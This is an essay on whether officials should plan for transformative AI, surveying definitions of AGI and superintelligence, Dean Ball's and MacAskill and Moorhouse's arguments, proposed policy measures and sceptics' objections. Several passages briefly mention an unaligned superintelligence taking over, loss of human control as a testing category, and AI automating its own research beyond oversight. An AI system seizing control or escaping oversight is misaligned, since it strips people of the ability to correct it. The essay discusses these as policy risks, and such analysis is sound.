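# Should policymakers plan for transformative AI when the idea is unpopular?

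## What planning for transformative AI means, and in what ways it is unpopular

Transformative AI means possible future artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people think government officials should already be planning for it, others think the prospect is hype, and others want the law to forbid anyone from building it. Officials who take the idea seriously may lose votes or standing among colleagues, and the dispute is over whether they should do so anyway. Much of the dispute arises because people use "AI", "planning" and "unpopular" to mean several different things.

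### Three terms for future AI

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave "transformative AI" its usual meaning. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used the term for AI that would bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is unusual for a technology because it specifies how large the effect must be, but not what kind of system must produce it. A system that outperforms people in a wide range of jobs could qualify, and so could one that does little except speed up science, if the resulting discoveries led to a large enough change. The drawback is that no laboratory test can confirm that a system is transformative. An evaluator can check whether a model writes working software, but whether the model is transformative depends on how much that software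 changes society.

People also underestimate how large a change the term implies. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* distinguishes it from "transformative technologies" and a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refer to much smaller changes. Some economists use a stricter definition. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) applies the term only to AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. An AI that replaced all office workers but not plumbers would meet Karnofsky's definition but not this one.

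Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a system's ability to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the competing definitions, rightly distinguishes this ability from economy-wide impact. Firms might take decades to use a machine that matches their staff, and a machine with large gaps in its abilities might still transform an economy.

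*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) quantifies AGI by splitting human cognition into ten domains and scoring models on each. Its coauthors include both Yoshua Bengio, who warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the claims made for language models. On that scale, two models that are now old, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), scored 27% and 57% respectively, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). GPT-5 did well at reading, writing and mathematics but badly at storing long-term memories.

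No such scale has settled the usage, and writers classify much the same chatbots differently. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites claims, some from 2023, that existing models already count as AGI. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) classifies generative AI as narrow AI, along with chess programs.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term, and *AI as IA* (2025) points out that he also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligence, which outperforms everyone at one thing but is useless elsewhere. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares superintelligence with large organisations of humans rather than individuals. It also suggests that the arrival of human-level AI is better pictured as a series of transformative changes than as the single sudden shock people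 commonly imagine. If that is right, it would be a mistake for officials to prepare for a single date.

Writers often conflate AGI and superintelligence, as *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) documents. This does little harm in conversation, but it could do a lot in a statute, because legislators can define "superintelligence" more broadly than philosophers do, and what a ban covers depends on their wording.

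In a hypothetical state, the chief information officer and the labour commissioner both tell the governor that the state must prepare for AI. The information officer means chatbots that summarise case files and sometimes make up a citation. She wants procurement rules, privacy terms and staff training. The commissioner means systems that could do all of a caseworker's job, and most other desk jobs in the state, with a handful of people supervising. He wants to know what would happen to income-tax receipts and the unemployment fund. The governor thinks they agree, but they disagree about nearly everything that matters to the budget, even if the information officer thinks the chatbots are superb.

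### Four things an official might do

"Planning" is an even vaguer term. Ben Buchanan, a senior AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade and pressed journalists and policymakers to take it seriously. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* asks in response what taking it seriously would involve. The advice has not become much more specific since. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at the policy institute RAND, says that now is the time to prepare. An official could agree with both Buchanan and Steratore and still do any of four different things.

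The least demanding kind of planning is to think the possibility through. Treasury analysts, for example, might work out what would happen to revenue if wages shrank as a share of income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* does similar work, tracing how a list of proposed policies would affect inequality in three scenarios: one where AI is only a tool, one where it fully automates some essential tasks, and one where it automates all of them. Analysts can do this without believing that the last scenario will happen. The work takes staff time, and the people who do it risk looking foolish.

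Officials can also build the capacity to monitor and respond by requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and report accidents, collecting better data on jobs, and hiring people who understand the systems. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes its earlier lobbying in these terms. He lists transparency laws, data on AI's effects on labour, and export controls on chips, all measures meant to keep options open and show the world what was coming. Anthropic backed disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. Its rival OpenAI repeats in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it wants the law to make laboratories track and publish signs that AI is speeding up the development of AI.

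Several of these are plausible no-regrets policies, meaning they are worth adopting whether or not transformative AI arrives. Good employment statistics, for example, are useful either way. Export controls, which are also on Amodei's list, fit this description less well because chipmakers lose sales as soon as the controls apply.

Adopting rules with real drawbacks is a different kind of commitment, and Amodei now proposes such a rule. An outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block the release of a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Such a rule delays products and may keep some off the market. Early rules also tend to persist after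 their assumptions have proved wrong, a problem known as lock-in. Amodei bases his case on dangers he says are already here, above all cyberattack, so a legislator could vote for the proposal without having any opinion on transformative AI.

Finally, a government can stop development by forbidding anyone to train systems beyond some level of ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the field closely, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that society could stop the laboratories, or they could stop themselves. A ban counts as planning because a government has to define the technology, detect it and punish people for building it, which it would hardly do if it thought the technology impossible. Amodei reserves tougher measures than those he proposes for when AI systems look less like aircraft and more like weapons-grade nuclear material.

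Someone can support one of these activities without supporting the next. In the Hyperdimensional essay *How I Approach AI Policy*, the policy writer Dean Ball calls for serious thought about transformative AI whatever the reputational risk, but demands much more confidence before adopting rules that carry real costs. Yet people who say "we should plan" and mean an afternoon's scenario exercise are answered as if they wanted a licensing regime.

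### Two ways to be unpopular

Officials who raise the idea of transformative AI can lose their reputation for good sense among colleagues, experts and journalists. In 2025, Ball described a setting in which even a serious reference to such future systems gets the speaker "branded as an outcast in much of polite society".

Some of the idea's unpopularity comes from its vocabulary. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, and the investor Ian Hogarth's use of the phrase "God-like AI". An official who says "AGI" in a budget hearing is associated with such claims whether or not she wants to be. She may also sound as if she is repeating a sales pitch, because the firms that talk most about AGI are raising money to build it.

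Voters, meanwhile, can dislike the technology itself. They may fear for their jobs or object to a data centre at the edge of town, and an official who goes against them loses votes. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres largely expresses broader economic worries about AI. He may be right, but he runs a company that needs data centres, and some households may only be worried about their electricity bills.

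An official can easily be unpopular with voters but not with colleagues, or the reverse. Suppose a county commissioner fights a proposed data centre and calls AI a racket. Her voters approve, and her colleagues think no less of her, because nothing she has said requires a belief in machines that match human minds. If she adds that such machines may exist within ten years, the voters may well stay with her while her colleagues stop taking her seriously. An economic development officer who courts the same data centre for its tax revenue has the opposite problem. He sounds sensible at conferences, but his mayor may lose the next election over the project.

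We therefore can't infer from voters' dislike of AI whether they would dislike planning for it. A voter who resents AI companies might welcome the government testing their products or shutting them down, but object to it subsidising them. Embarrassment among colleagues is different because it comes from the idea of transformative AI itself, so it can deter even planning that places almost no burden on the public. That embarrassment may be weakening. Amodei reports that many policymakers have become more open to acting since Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI poses real risks to cybersecurity, though he is hardly a neutral observer.

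### Why the question is live in late 2026

Current AI systems are very strong at some work and surprisingly weak at other work. Anthropic says an engineer asked its model Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system from an empty folder, and eight days later the model had produced one that boots on a laptop (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). OpenAI's restricted security model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published new tests in which the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Those are mostly tasks with a checkable answer. When METR asked models to design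 new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Performance inside real organisations is also more modest. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI and found none that met its standard for an employee. The matter is pressing because AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the assessors concluded that Anthropic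 is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the gain probably comes from staff using AI, chiefly as an assistant.

People who look at this record give officials three kinds of advice. Some say to take transformative AI seriously and plan for it now, even if officials lose standing or votes. Others say to dismiss it as hype or myth and attend to the AI that already exists. A third group says to make it illegal to build such systems.

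## The case that officials are obliged to plan for it

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, says officials must think about transformative AI, even though he believes existing law can mostly cope with today's language models and wants a lot of evidence before he will support a costly regulation. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes that failing to contemplate transformative AI would be "a devastating betrayal of our children and all future humans".

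The argument takes up about one sentence of the essay. Ball doesn't number his premises, but they come out roughly like this:

1. The leading AI laboratories are seriously trying to build transformative AI.
2. If they succeed, people will have to rethink government and almost every other institution.
3. Refusing to contemplate that prospect would betray our children and everyone who comes after them, and neither a damaged reputation nor emotional exhaustion is a good enough excuse.

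Ball concludes that we ought to contemplate transformative AI seriously. That "we" includes everyone, but if the argument works, it applies to officials first. A dentist who never thinks about AI lets down hardly anyone, whereas a finance minister's job includes asking where the money will come from in ten years.

### What Ball thinks is missing

Ball thinks that current models lack two abilities, however much computing power goes into them. The first is pursuing an aim for months and changing course sensibly when obstacles arise. The second is learning from experience. A model today "remembers" a user because software saves some facts and adds them to the text the model reads before each reply. A manager who has lived through a disastrous office move, by contrast, learns to distrust landlords' completion dates without needing a written reminder.

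Ball doesn't know whether these are the only two gaps, but assumes so for the sake of the essay. He guesses that someone will first build a system without them between 2029 and 2035. He wouldn't be that surprised if it happened much sooner, or surprised at all if it happened much later. With a range that loose, the obligation to plan has to depend on the prospect being real enough to deserve attention now, rather than on the date.

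### Do the premises hold?

The laboratories are trying to build the systems Ball describes, and this is the easiest part to check. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) collects their leaders' statements about getting AI to take over AI research, which would be a long step towards such systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that AI might be only a year or two from building its own next generation. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said in May that all the leading laboratories were focused on AI that improves itself.

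All of them had reasons to sound ambitious. But in July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who reprinted the statement in his newsletter, lists chief scientists and company founders among the signatories. Asking for help to slow a technology is a strange way to promote it, although a cynic could reply that the request advertises how fast the technology is advancing. Pay is better evidence that the companies believe their own claims. Ball notes in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that laboratories routinely offer their most sought-after staff tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

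Ball's argument depends on the unstated premise that the attempt has more than a negligible chance of success. Without that premise, the seriousness of the people attempting it wouldn't be enough to justify a plan. Isaac Newton, who ran the Royal Mint, was serious about alchemy, but England never needed to plan for cheap gold.

There is some evidence on both of the gaps he named. In February 2026 he wrote that models were still unreliable at running experiments over several days and often failed completely at coming up with interesting research ideas. METR's later tests suggest that the first weakness has shrunk, at least where someone can check the answer. Models seem less advanced at learning from experience. In February Ball still listed continual learning among the problems that automated research might one day solve.

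Observers also disagree about what is happening inside the laboratories. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, reports that some people see the start of a loop in which AI improves AI, while others see researchers using a handy tool. Fist and colleagues found that the measurements conflict too. Anthropic's benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but as of August, independent figures from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. This leaves plenty of doubt about the timing, though the record is much better than the one the alchemists had.

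The premise about institutions can be read as true by definition, because "transformative" describes the size of the effect. But the laboratories are trying to build a machine with certain abilities, which may or may not have an effect that large.

Ball argues that once AI can work for months and learn on the job, someone will use it to run a company with only a handful of human overseers. Unless the law forbids them, he expects such companies to multiply, prefer to deal with one another, and beat firms that still rely on people. Most countries' labour law and income tax would then fit the economy badly. Amodei gives an example that is easier to imagine. A drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European approval, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work. If AI produced far more candidates, and better ones, the agencies would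 be unable to keep up.

Even Gary Marcus accepts a version of this premise. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, he disputes that AGI is close but says he completely agrees that it "will matter a lot when it comes". Ball himself raises a stronger objection. Automated AI research might only bring faster progress of the familiar kind, and he thinks this could matter less than many in the industry believe. So the premise should read "may well have to rethink" instead of "will have to". The weaker wording is enough for Ball's purpose, because officials don't need to be certain of an outcome to have reason to plan for it.

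"Betrayal" is a strong word for declining to think about something, but it fits officials better than most people because other people depend on them. A minister who avoids the subject for fear of her colleagues' ridicule spares herself some embarrassment but leaves the public at risk of being unprepared. Still, Ball's phrase "no matter the reputational risks" goes too far, because officials need their reputations to get anything done. If a health minister discredits herself with a speech about superintelligence just before parliament votes on her vaccination budget, some children may miss their vaccines. That is a good reason for her to keep quiet in public that month, but not to avoid thinking about the matter, since she can always ask two analysts for a private memo.

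Officials can't plan for every conceivable upheaval, but they can start with the ones that capable people are working hard to bring about. Transformative AI belongs in that group because companies are hiring engineers to build it, unlike natural disasters such as a supervolcano eruption.

A third objection to a duty to think ahead comes from Ball's own view of democracy. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democratic society is "sort of meant to be reactive", in that the public has an impulse and the government responds to it. But a reactive government can still have a duty to think ahead, just as a fire brigade responds to emergencies and spends much of its time training for them.

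### How much planning the argument supports

Ball's conclusion supports the least demanding kind of planning, which is to think the possibility through. He also favours building some capacity, provided it would be useful even without transformative AI. When critics complained that the federal AI Action Plan, which he worked on, was a "no regrets" document that dodged hard trade-offs, he replied that no regrets was exactly the right posture. His argument doesn't by itself justify a licensing regime or a ban.

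Is a duty merely to contemplate worth having, then? An official could read one report, feel suitably grave and go to lunch.

But it is possible to tell whether someone has done the thinking. A treasury that has done it can already say how much of its revenue depends on wages, which figures would show that dependence becoming a problem, and who would tell the minister, instead of having to work this out during an emergency. Ball had said publicly which new ability in AI models would make him more willing to support a safety law, so he had something to compare the news with when OpenAI released a model that had it, and he changed his position.

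Thinking ahead also saves time when time may be short. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) quotes Robert Kennedy on the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy believed that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different course, with far more risks.

The objection does succeed against officials who commission the memo and then do nothing with it. Ball's argument includes no deadline, so they could go on contemplating indefinitely.

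### Why some preparation can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse try to estimate the deadline for planning. They expect an "intelligence explosion", a term that goes back to the computer scientist I. J. Good in the 1960s. They estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that done by people. AI contributes little research for now, so its growth barely affects the total. Once AI does about as much research as people do, the total starts to grow at closer to AI's rate, and a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years.

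They think this is more likely than not to happen this century and may well begin within a decade, though they allow that deep learning could end up only as important as the personal computer or the internet. The estimate of what AI contributes is the weakest step, since it assumes that more computing and better algorithms translate into more useful research. The case for early preparation holds even if progress falls short of a century's worth in a decade, as long as change comes faster than governments can organise themselves.

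MacAskill and Moorhouse give four main reasons to work today on problems other than alignment, which means making AI reliably do what people intend. They reject the argument that alignment is the only problem that needs work now. According to that argument, if someone builds a superintelligence that is not aligned, it may take over, and then no other preparation will have mattered. If it is aligned, we can ask it to solve the remaining problems.

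Some challenges will arrive before AI is good enough to help with them. A faction in a government might use AI of middling ability to take control of the state. It would be useless to hope that a later, wiser system would restore democracy, because the faction would own that system. AI that can flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods may also come before AI that can help anyone manage the effects.

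Early decisions also set precedents. The norms countries are now working out for autonomous weapons may affect how large their drone armies become. The last major agreement on outer space has been effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new agreements by around 2027. A clause about mining asteroids, written with today's rockets in mind, could later govern resources that AI-run industry has made enormously valuable.

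Time lags are another reason to plan ahead. A cleverer adviser wouldn't much shorten a treaty negotiation, a term of office or professional training. During the pandemic, American regulators held the key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Officials who want a rule like that to allow exceptions in an emergency have to change it beforehand.

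Finally, some agreements are easier to reach while nobody knows who will gain from breaking them. Suppose the United States and China each have some chance of reaching superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it. The average share is the same, but the gamble has an 80% chance of leaving the country with nothing. If a country valued its share by the square root, a fairly mild aversion to risk, it would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 4%. Both countries should therefore want to promise now to share, because once one of them has won, it will have no reason to.

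Some of these reasons are better guides to action than others. The sharing agreement is sound in principle, but the country that wins is the one best able to ignore it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard. A domestic version looks more practical. Almost everyone in a democracy can agree today that no small group should be able to use AI to seize the government, and the courts and legislatures that would enforce such a rule already exist.

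The argument from precedent can also count against acting early. If a space agreement can last 60 years, so can a bad agreement on AI, and we are more likely to write a bad one before we understand the technology. The argument from time lags is the most persuasive of the four because it requires little foresight. An official doesn't have to know what AI will do in 2032 to know that hiring and training people who understand it takes years.

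MacAskill and Moorhouse don't want officials to prepare for everything. Searching by hand for new drug candidates, for example, may be poor value if AI is about to get much better at it. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology and technologies that reshape human preferences until AI can help, because both will probably arrive late. They do want a few people to develop expertise in them.

They reply to those who would still wait for proof that it is too late to buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. This is the evidence dilemma, and they think it favours acting early because much of the preparation costs little if the explosion never comes. The comparison makes their case look a little stronger than it is, because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down and nobody has a comparable figure for intelligence explosions. The insurance argument works for the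 cheap measures on their list, but others would be expensive or contentious and each needs its own defence, such as legal rights for digital minds, or speeding up AI progress now so that the later surge is less abrupt.

### Why officials were hard to convince

In June 2026, Amodei gave his account of why so few officials had acted earlier. He says people at Anthropic expected from the trend that AI would reshape the whole policy landscape within a few years, while policymakers judged AI by what it could do at the time, when it resembled a consumer app or cryptocurrency. He adds that even willing officials would have struggled to design good rules, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take.

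He supports that last point with the example of his own company, Anthropic, which had written a voluntary list of safety requirements for its future models. He says that with any such fixed list, items that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Because a statute is harder to rewrite than a company's own policy, Anthropic lobbied for disclosure first and left tougher rules for later.

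Amodei now calls the evidence "undeniable", but he relies mainly on Mythos Preview, his own company's product. Anthropic also plans to put substantial money behind its proposals on testing and job losses, and a large company can usually absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a small competitor. We should therefore discount his claim to have seen "clearly" where things were heading. His admission that early laws would probably have missed their target is easier to believe, because it makes the officials who turned him down look fairly sensible. It also fits Ball's position that the danger was worth thinking about before it was worth legislating against.

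### What preparation would consist of

Timothy Lee complained in Understanding AI that nobody knows what to do about AGI. He was responding to *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), an interview in which Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* made much the same point to Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser. Klein said that people announce what may be the most transformative technology in history, but things get "a little hazy" when someone asks what to do about it. Buchanan answered that someone can consistently see a technology coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He pointed to controls on chip exports and to the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up to build expertise.

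Buchanan is right that someone can foresee a problem without knowing how to deal with its effects. But the forecast gave governments little to act on, so Lee's complaint was fair at the time.

It is less fair now. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations and, for nearly every one, named the body that should carry it out. They chose measures that address serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and have some benefit even if AI never automates its own research. They ruled out measures that would handicap the more cautious companies and countries or create a regulator likely to be misused.

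Ball has become more specific too. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), he still opposes detailed safety standards because he doubts that officials could write good ones. But he wants private experts, under federal oversight, to check whether laboratories keep their own safety promises. He compares the current situation to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without having anyone audit them. Within a day of OpenAI releasing a new model in February, a campaign group accused the company of breaking California's disclosure law. No trusted body existed to settle the dispute, so people argued about it online. Ball discloses that he advises organisations working on such checks and holds a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

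The table lists some of the measures that these writers propose.

| Measure | What it is for | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute | Lets the government judge companies' claims for itself | Fist and colleagues |
| Laws on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers that cover automated AI research | Shows officials a change that is happening behind closed doors | Fist and colleagues |
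| Independent checks on laboratories' safety promises | Makes disclosures trustworthy | Ball, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* |
| An agreed trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers | Stops a series of modest advances from passing without anyone making a decision | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
| Test sites, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre | Develops ways for countries to check that others are keeping an AI agreement | Fist and colleagues |
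| Access to the best models, and training, for civil servants who do sensitive work | Lets officials use AI advice when they have to decide quickly | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
| Better statistics on AI and jobs | Distinguishes job losses caused by AI from the rest | Amodei |
| Wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job | Supports people while they change careers | Amodei |
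| Standards for accepting AI simulations in place of some drug tests | Keeps drug approval from jamming | Amodei |

Most of these measures would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Companies' safety promises, for instance, already need checking. But a few measures have drawbacks. Wage insurance could be expensive, and Amodei says we should accept its inefficiencies. Giving civil servants better AI means relaxing some data privacy rules. Ball told Wiblin that many of those rules are an unnecessary obstacle, but the people whose tax and medical records they protect may disagree.

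The measures also depend on one another. A trigger point is useful only if someone outside the company can tell when AI has reached it, which is difficult if the company can redact the evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's assessment. Fist and colleagues' most ambitious idea relies on the same kind of monitoring. They want the government to decide in advance which kinds of automated research carry severe risks, then encourage any company that crosses that threshold to move computing power and staff into applying existing AI or making the research safer.

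The introduction to *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* (2026), on the economics blog Noahpinion, concedes that "nobody really knows what precautions will be sufficient". This differs from Lee's complaint. A town can know that it needs a higher flood wall without knowing exactly how high, and it would be odd to build nothing for that reason.

Lee's objection is still a good one when applied to the institutions Ball says we would have to rethink. Nearly everything in the table is about watching AI companies or getting existing agencies to work faster. If firms with hardly any employees came to dominate an industry, what would replace the taxes people now pay on their wages? Amodei suggests long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, but he doesn't say how high the taxes would be or when they should start. Ball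 wants people to imagine new institutions and lay their foundations, but he doesn't say what the institutions are. If a finance minister finds that nobody has worked this out, her two analysts could work on it.

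## The case for dismissing it

Plenty of people would tell that finance minister to give her two analysts something else to do. They offer four different reasons, often several in the same article:

- AGI is a confused idea, or an impossible one.
- AGI is possible, but it isn't near.
- Talk of AGI serves the companies that say they are building it.
- Attention to AGI crowds out attention to the harm that AI does now.

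Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who studies internet governance, makes two of these arguments in one subtitle. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Whether AGI is an illusion and whether it distracts people are separate questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the other.

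The four reasons are independent, so an official who has a good answer to one still has to deal with the other three. If a company released a system next month that could do everything a caseworker does, and most other desk jobs as well, nobody could still say that such systems are far away, and anyone who had called them impossible would have to explain this one. But the company would profit more than ever from talk of AGI, and officials impressed by the new system might still neglect a benefits program that wrongly rejects claims. If instead a charity with nothing to sell did all the research, nobody could accuse it of drumming up investment, but AGI might still be a confused idea, or a century away.

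### A word that keeps changing its meaning

Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, traced how the definition of AGI changed during Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan. It starts as a system that does basically anything a person could do behind a computer, but better. It then narrows to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", broadens to cover almost any cognitive task, and ends as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that calculators and automated telephone switchboards would meet that last definition.

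Executives don't agree on a definition either. Amodei has described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested one that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of technology companies, cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft uses a financial definition, AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

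AI Now's 2025 chapter on AGI traces the term to 1997, when it was used in contrast to "expert systems", programs that follow hand-written rules in one narrow field. Most researchers then moved on to deep learning. Companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s, and according to AI Now, it later became central to their marketing.

Salvaggio thinks the vagueness damages research as well as conversation. If nobody has defined AGI or said how to measure it, a company can present almost any new product as a step towards it. People also start to treat engineering successes as scientific findings. A bridge that bears weight is an engineering success, but it doesn't confirm a theory that bridges understand gravity. In the same way, he argues, a program's ability to write good sentences doesn't confirm that it is on a path to general intelligence.

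Other critics go further and say that transformative AI is impossible. Mueller, in *The Myth of AGI*, the white paper that preceded his article, traces the doomsday scenarios to three connected fallacies: that a machine can have general intelligence, that it would develop its own aims and survival instinct, and that superior calculation would give it unlimited control over the physical world and human institutions. AI Now quotes the political scientist Henry Farrell, who denies that a large model could ever have the kind of intelligence found in people "or even bumble-bees". On this view, a model can only compress and remix what people have already made.

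In early 2026, a commentary in *Nature* argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models meet the standard we apply to people, as long as we don't ask for perfection. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replied that the argument works only "if we squint", and objected to the theory of mind behind it, functionalism, which identifies thinking with behaving in the right way. Well-informed people can therefore look at the same chatbots and conclude that AGI is here, is coming, or can never exist, which is a good reason to distrust the word.

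It is a much weaker reason not to plan. Treasury analysts studying what would happen if software took over most desk jobs need a list of jobs and a table of tax receipts, but they don't need a theory of intelligence. Even the definition that Salvaggio finds absurdly loose describes something a labour ministry would care about. People once worked as "computers", doing calculations by hand, until calculating machines replaced them.

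His bridge analogy has a similar problem. A bridge doesn't understand gravity, but a lorry driver only needs it to stay up. If a program handles a caseworker's files correctly, she may lose her job whether or not it understands them. Mueller's fallacies concern scenarios in which AGI destroys humanity. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect AI to shrink the income-tax base.

The complaint about vagueness is strongest when officials want to write AGI into a law or a national goal. Salvaggio asks them to demand specifics whenever someone claims that a system can or will do something without human oversight. Planners should take this advice too, because analysts asked to "prepare for AGI" will probably spend their time defining the term.

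### Possible, but not soon

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a "normal" technology, a broad category that includes electricity and the internet. Their argument doesn't require AGI to be impossible. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes their claim as placing AI in the same lineage as the car. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI will end work or human life, arriving too fast for anybody to adapt.

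Their argument is mainly about speed. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to try the product, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around it. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is a product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps, and the later adaptation might be software tailored to each person. Each stage has its own delays, and a better model directly shortens only the first. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign whole buildings around them.

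This is why Narayanan sees a "big gap between models and products". We can't judge from a model's test scores whether a product that uses it is any good, let alone predict how long a hospital will take to change its procedures.

Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion to the essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in September 2025. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, and a number of people disappointed by it seemed to be adopting the "normal technology" view. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that these people might not have understood the view. They asked how good the evidence for someone's earlier opinion had been if one product could change their mind about the whole course of AI.

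That is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to test. If a disappointing model is no evidence for it, an impressive model can't be much evidence against it. The relevant evidence is how quickly firms and agencies change, which takes years to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge something like this when they call their position a worldview and say that rival worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them.

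oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But the blogger thinks AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, which would make "normal" an odd word for it. Narayanan and Kapoor also made predictions that events could disprove, about how little AI will improve on trained people at forecasting and persuasion. The same critique, in the version on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, lists these as likely to fail.

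Narayanan may not be dismissing transformative AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets his comments as predicting gradual progress over the next few decades to AGI or something very like it. If that is correct, he and Karnofsky might agree about the size of the change but would disagree about its speed and about whether people would remain in control.

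The essay's policy advice isn't dismissive either. As oliviahelens summarises it, officials should make reducing uncertainty a main goal and build resilience, so that society can absorb harm from any source. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. A minister who followed them would not ban anything or require licences for models because of such fears. But better job statistics and incident reports reduce uncertainty, so she could adopt much of what Ball and others want without changing her mind about the future.

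### What the researchers' survey asked

Sceptics most often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large society of AI researchers, in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The association surveyed its wider community alongside a report by a panel of 24 researchers, published in March 2025.

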